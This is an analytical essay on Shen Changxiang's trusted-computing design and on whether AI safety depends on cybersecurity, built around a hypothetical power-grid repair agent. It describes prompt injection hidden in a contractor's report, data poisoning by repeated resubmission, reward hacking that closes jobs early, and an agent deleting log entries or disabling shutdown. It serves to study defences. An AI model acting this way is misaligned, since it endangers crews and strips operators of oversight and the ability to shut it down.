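中华网 names two ready-made AI machines with the design built in, a DeepSeek appliance from Huatech and a large-model appliance from 旋极安辰 (Xuanji Anchen). It says both integrate trusted computing 3.0 deeply with mainstream AI frameworks and are quick to deploy. The article cites no test of either product and ends with a disclaimer that readers should not use it as a basis for buying.

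The encryption is also less valuable for this model than it sounds, because DeepSeek publishes the weights. It would matter more for a customer who had trained the model further on private documents. Integrity checks make more sense, since even a public model is worth protecting from alteration. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each, a full hash would take about 11 minutes at 1 GB per second. A buyer would want to know whether the appliance hashes the whole file, how often it does so, and whether it checks the accelerators.

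### Can defenders patch fast enough?

The vendors argue that the problem is urgent because AI now finds and exploits flaws faster than people can fix them. 中华网 cites a Claude model that took four hours in early 2026 to build a working attack on the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese researchers with no product to sell, also describes AI-driven attacks as increasingly stealthy and quick to change. In April 2026, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao warned that groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level attack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

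None of this tests Shen's design. The scientists' warning is a forecast, and 中华网 does not say whether the FreeBSD machine had a TPCM, so its example does not show whether trusted computing would have stopped the attack.

The point about patching is sound. If an AI can exploit a flaw four hours after it becomes public, and a company takes 14 days to test and install the patch, the company is exposed for 332 hours. Even if it does this in one day, it is exposed for 20 hours. Defenders can use AI to write patches too, but they still have to test them and restart machines, and they can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

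Even people who like the immune system as a model disagree about what follows from it. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for a "digital immune system" for the United States, meaning defensive AI that can fight back. Shen's allowlist blocks new malicious programs without having to recognise them, so it copes well with the speed at which new malware appears. But an AI that can't run its own programs can still try stolen passwords and the administrator's tools, which are on the list. Defensive AI might notice that an administrator is suddenly copying every database at midnight, though it will also raise false alarms. A company could well want both an allowlist and defensive AI.

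Trusted computing can even slow patching, because every patch changes a hash and the new reference value must be approved. If approval takes an extra day, the company that was exposed for 20 hours would be exposed for 44. Suppliers can avoid most of that delay by signing the new reference values and shipping them with the patch.

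## Whether AI safety rests on cybersecurity

Shen came closest to stating the claim in Nanchang in May 2019, when he said that without cybersecurity the whole information society and "intelligent society" would become "ruins in the dark". The term he used, 网络安全, is narrower than *anquan* and means cybersecurity in particular. He did not set out an argument about AI, but his view of computers suggests one:

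1. An AI system consists of software and data on computers.
2. Whoever controls a computer can alter the model on it, the data the model uses or the answers that come out.
3. Therefore, nobody can rely on an AI system to be safe if an attacker may control its computer.

### Necessary or sufficient?

The argument is about what people can rely on. If an intruder only wanted to use the processor to mine cryptocurrency, the model would go on behaving well, but its users would no longer have good grounds for trusting it, because the intruder could change it at any time. The argument doesn't apply to safeguards that don't run on a computer. For example, a hospital pump valve that physically can't pass more than 5 ml a minute limits the dose whatever happens to the software.

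With that exception, cybersecurity is necessary for AI safety. It doesn't follow that cybersecurity is sufficient, or even that it should come first. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of keeping attackers out of its AI system for a year. Suppose also that the model, if nobody tampers with it, has an 80% chance of getting through the year without doing serious harm. If every break-in counts as a failure, the chance of a safe year is

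0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

Perfect cybersecurity would raise this to 80%, while a perfect model would raise it to 95%. If the two figures were swapped, the company would gain more from cybersecurity.

*Security-First AI*, which distinguishes security from safety, makes a claim much like Shen's. It argues that developers should prioritise security because work on safety, transparency and alignment depends on it. That work does depend on security, but it doesn't follow that developers should prioritise security. A company with well-defended servers and an unreliable model should work on the model. *机密计算保障人工智能系统安全研究报告* (2025), a Chinese report on confidential computing, likewise calls system security the most basic and important kind, because higher-level safeguards depend on it. But it lists bias and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions under a separate heading, and protecting the system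 does little about either.

Shen asserts only that cybersecurity is necessary. In Nanchang he called security the precondition of development, and he doesn't say in any of his dated speeches that a secure computer makes the AI on it safe. He did blur the difference between the two when he said that active immunity protects a program's logic from tampering and so achieves "correct computing". That is nearly true of a payroll program, because a programmer wrote the formula for everyone's wages and an unaltered program will follow it. But a language model's formula is produced by training, not written by a programmer, so an unaltered model can still be wrong in ways its developers never chose.

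The argument also supports cybersecurity in general, but Shen recommends a particular kind. 中华网 reported that in his November 2026 keynote he described trusted computing as the core support for protecting critical infrastructure. An operator could accept all three steps above and still choose a different way to keep attackers out.

### Four ways to send a crew to a live wire

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. The agent reads engineers' reports, arranges for lines to be switched off, and marks each one as dead in a shared record so that a crew can start work. The company's worst fear is that the record will show a live line as dead. This could happen in at least four ways, and trusted computing works much better against some of them than others.

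An intruder might edit the model's weights after the company has approved them, so that the agent always marks line 14 as dead. Shen's design works best against this kind of attack. The edited file has a different hash, so the TSB blocks it from loading. Access control might also prevent the edit by letting only the update service write to the file. The copy in the accelerators' memory is harder to check. Still, the foundation claim plainly holds here, because earlier safety tests are worthless if somebody has since replaced the model that passed them.

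Harmful examples might instead have been in the training data from the start, in records that the company approved as genuine. The company computed its reference value from those records, so measuring the data would not reveal them. Screening the content could catch the harmful examples, but an attacker could keep rewriting and resubmitting them until a version passed.

Access control could make this sort of trial and error harder by limiting who can submit data and how often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.99^10), and about a 99% chance in 500. The real odds would be worse for the defender, because an attacker learns from each failure. But an attacker who has a copy of the screen can practise elsewhere, and a contributor with permission to submit data may be the attacker. If an attack gets past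 these controls, the company depends on testing the finished model, and how to do that is still a research problem. At a conference in Chongqing in September 2026, Wu Shizhong of the Chinese Academy of Engineering spoke on the open scientific questions in testing the safety of language models, according to 重庆日报's *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞 院士专家来渝论道* (2026).

A sound model can also go wrong because of what it reads. In a prompt injection, somebody hides hostile instructions in text the model will process. A contractor's report might include an instruction, in tiny white print, to mark line 14 as dead. The report is new, so there is no reference value to check it against, and every program file still matches its own. Access control can block only the action that follows, and only if a rule forbids it, although 中华网 carried a vendor's claim that access control can block prompt injection directly.

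The difficulty is built into four-element access control. The agent makes the same request, to write "dead" beside line 14, whether an honest engineer's report or a hidden instruction prompted it. The subject, object and operation are identical, and if the environment is too, the TSB has to make the same decision. According to 环球时报's *防新型网络攻击，中国启动"磐石之盾"* (2026), Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, made a related point in June 2026 when he warned that trust based on identity may fail once agents operate inside systems much as people do.

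A designer could avoid this by adding a condition to the environment, such as whether the agent has read any text from outside the company during the current task. If it has, a person must confirm the change. This would work, but if 200 of the day's 250 reports come from contractors, someone will have to confirm 200 changes, and by the afternoon that person may be approving them without checking.

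Finally, there may be no attacker. Suppose the developers rewarded the agent in training for closing repair jobs on time. It might learn to mark lines as dead without waiting for confirmation, to close jobs sooner. Nobody would have altered the weights, poisoned the data or hidden an instruction, so every hash would match, and measurement would protect the fault from change just as it would protect good behaviour. In the same June speech, Zhao said that giving agents the power to decide extends the risk from technical failures to runaway decisions.

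An access rule could let the agent write "dead" only if a sensor on the line reads zero volts. The system would then refuse the false entry, and nobody would need to know whether the cause was an intruder, bad data, a hidden instruction or a badly chosen reward. This is a considerable advantage over measurement, which can detect a problem only if somebody has changed something.

The rule works because the company foresaw the accident and could describe it in terms a computer can check. The same agent could also do harm by putting a cracked insulator at the bottom of the repair list. No simple rule can forbid that, because ranking repairs is the agent's job and some insulators may belong at the bottom.

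### Where other Chinese engineers put the foundation

Wu Jiangxing, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, shares Shen's low opinion of ordinary computers. At a conference on the Multi-Level Protection Scheme in January 2026, he said that the platforms and operating systems beneath AI can never be free of design weaknesses. But he saw a second inherent flaw, in the models themselves. According to 环球时报's *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026), he cited OpenAI research as mathematical proof that models will inevitably produce false statements, because they learn from the statistics of their training data. He also said that most current AI problems are internal failures that involve no attacker.

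"Inevitably" is too strong for a model that can decline to answer. If it said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, it would invent fewer facts, though it would also be less useful. Wu's remark about attackers matters more here because, if he is right, even perfect cybersecurity would not prevent most AI failures. However, he gave no count of failures, and a count could mislead anyway. Attackers choose where and when to strike, so one intruder who switches on a power line during a repair does more harm than a chatbot that invents a thousand book titles.

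Wu wants engineers to build safety into AI systems so that they need not keep patching them afterwards. He also recommends testing standards like those of the car industry, where manufacturers have to show both that the brakes work and that nobody has tampered with them. Fang Binxing and his co-authors also look beyond the computer. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the risks of language models to both the models' internal complexity and their interactions with the outside world.

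He Jifeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has promoted "trustworthy AI" since 2017. 科技日报's *可信能力将成为AI下一个"决胜点"* (2026) reports that he wants developers to build safety into a model from the start of its development, using formal methods and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend). His programme is easy to confuse with Shen's because Chinese uses one word, 可信, for both the "trusted" in trusted computing and the "trustworthy" in trustworthy AI. A computer that is trusted in Shen's sense can still run a model that is not trustworthy in He's.

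He's two methods, formal methods and alignment, would do different jobs for the repair scheduler. Engineers could use formal methods to prove that the surrounding software records a line as dead only when the sensor reads zero. To prove that the model ranks repairs sensibly, they would first need a mathematical definition of "sensibly". Without one, they would have to rely on alignment, which is far less exact. Alignment does at least address the agent that learned to close jobs too early, which measurement can't do.

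Chen Zuoning, also of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, sees the supply chain as the foundation of AI safety. 重庆日报 reported that at the Chongqing conference she called technology that is secure, reliable and under the country's own control "the precondition" for developing AI safely. Shen also favours Chinese chips and cryptography, so the two agree on a good deal. Domestic control would help against a foreign supplier who hides a back door in a chip, but not against the contractor's white print or the badly chosen reward, since both could originate in China.

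Chen's claim that safe AI requires domestic control is also hard to accept as a general rule. Few countries can make their own advanced chips, so if it were true, almost none could develop AI safely. The claim makes more sense as advice to a country that regards its foreign suppliers as possible attackers.

The term "active immunity" no longer refers only to Shen's design. At the June conference where Zhao Zhiguo spoke, Zhao Chunjiang of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called for a move from passive defence to active immunity. According to 环球时报, his proposal has five layers of protection: data, models, applications, detection and infrastructure. Shen's version relies mostly on infrastructure.

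None of these engineers criticises Shen by name in the reported remarks, and no direct criticism of his claim about AI seems to have appeared in print. He has said little about AI, so there isn't much to criticise. Critics would probably accept that AI needs secure computers and object only if he treated the rest of AI safety as secondary.

### Permissions, logs and the off switch

Shen could reply that the other safeguards run on computers too. Suppose a company accepts that its agent may have learned the wrong goal, so it limits the agent's permissions, logs everything the agent does and prepares a way to shut it down. These measures protect the company only if the agent can't rewrite its permissions, delete lines from the log or disable the shutdown program. So cybersecurity matters even when the model's weights are as approved and the danger comes from the model itself.

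A log of the agent's actions is one example of how the protection could work. Each time the agent acts, the host could send a new entry to the TPCM, which would mix it into a running hash, much as a TPM does with start-up measurements. If the agent later deletes the third of a thousand entries, anyone who recomputes the hash from the remaining 999 will get a value that doesn't match the one in the TPCM. The agent can't change the stored value to match, because the TPCM accepts only additions. This fits Shen's promise in his November keynote that attackers will be unable to deny what they did. But an agent that takes over the host can send false entries from then on, although it can't change earlier ones without being detected.

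Shutdown fits Shen's case even better. An agent with administrator rights could remove a shutdown program on the host, but the TPCM has its own processor and can cut the power from outside. This gives Shen an argument for a separate protective system, not just for good cybersecurity in general. But the company could get much the same benefit from a second computer that controls the power supply, or from a technician at the power switch.

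Even with all of this, the operators have to work out when to use the switch. If the agent writes plausible reports while neglecting dangerous repairs, the log will preserve those reports and the operators may see no reason to intervene, so they need some way to judge the agent's work, such as sending an engineer to inspect a random sample of the lines.

Cybersecurity can also depend on AI safety. Wu Hequan, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued at the June conference that people respond too slowly to attacks by swarms of agents, so defenders must use AI to hunt for threats and respond automatically. Their cybersecurity would then depend partly on whether that AI behaves well. Suppose a company has 400 software updates a week and lets an agent approve the new reference values. If the agent approves a malicious file, the TPCM will enforce a list that includes it, and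 every later measurement of that file will match. The company could also require a person to sign each approval, but that would bring back some of the delay it was trying to avoid.
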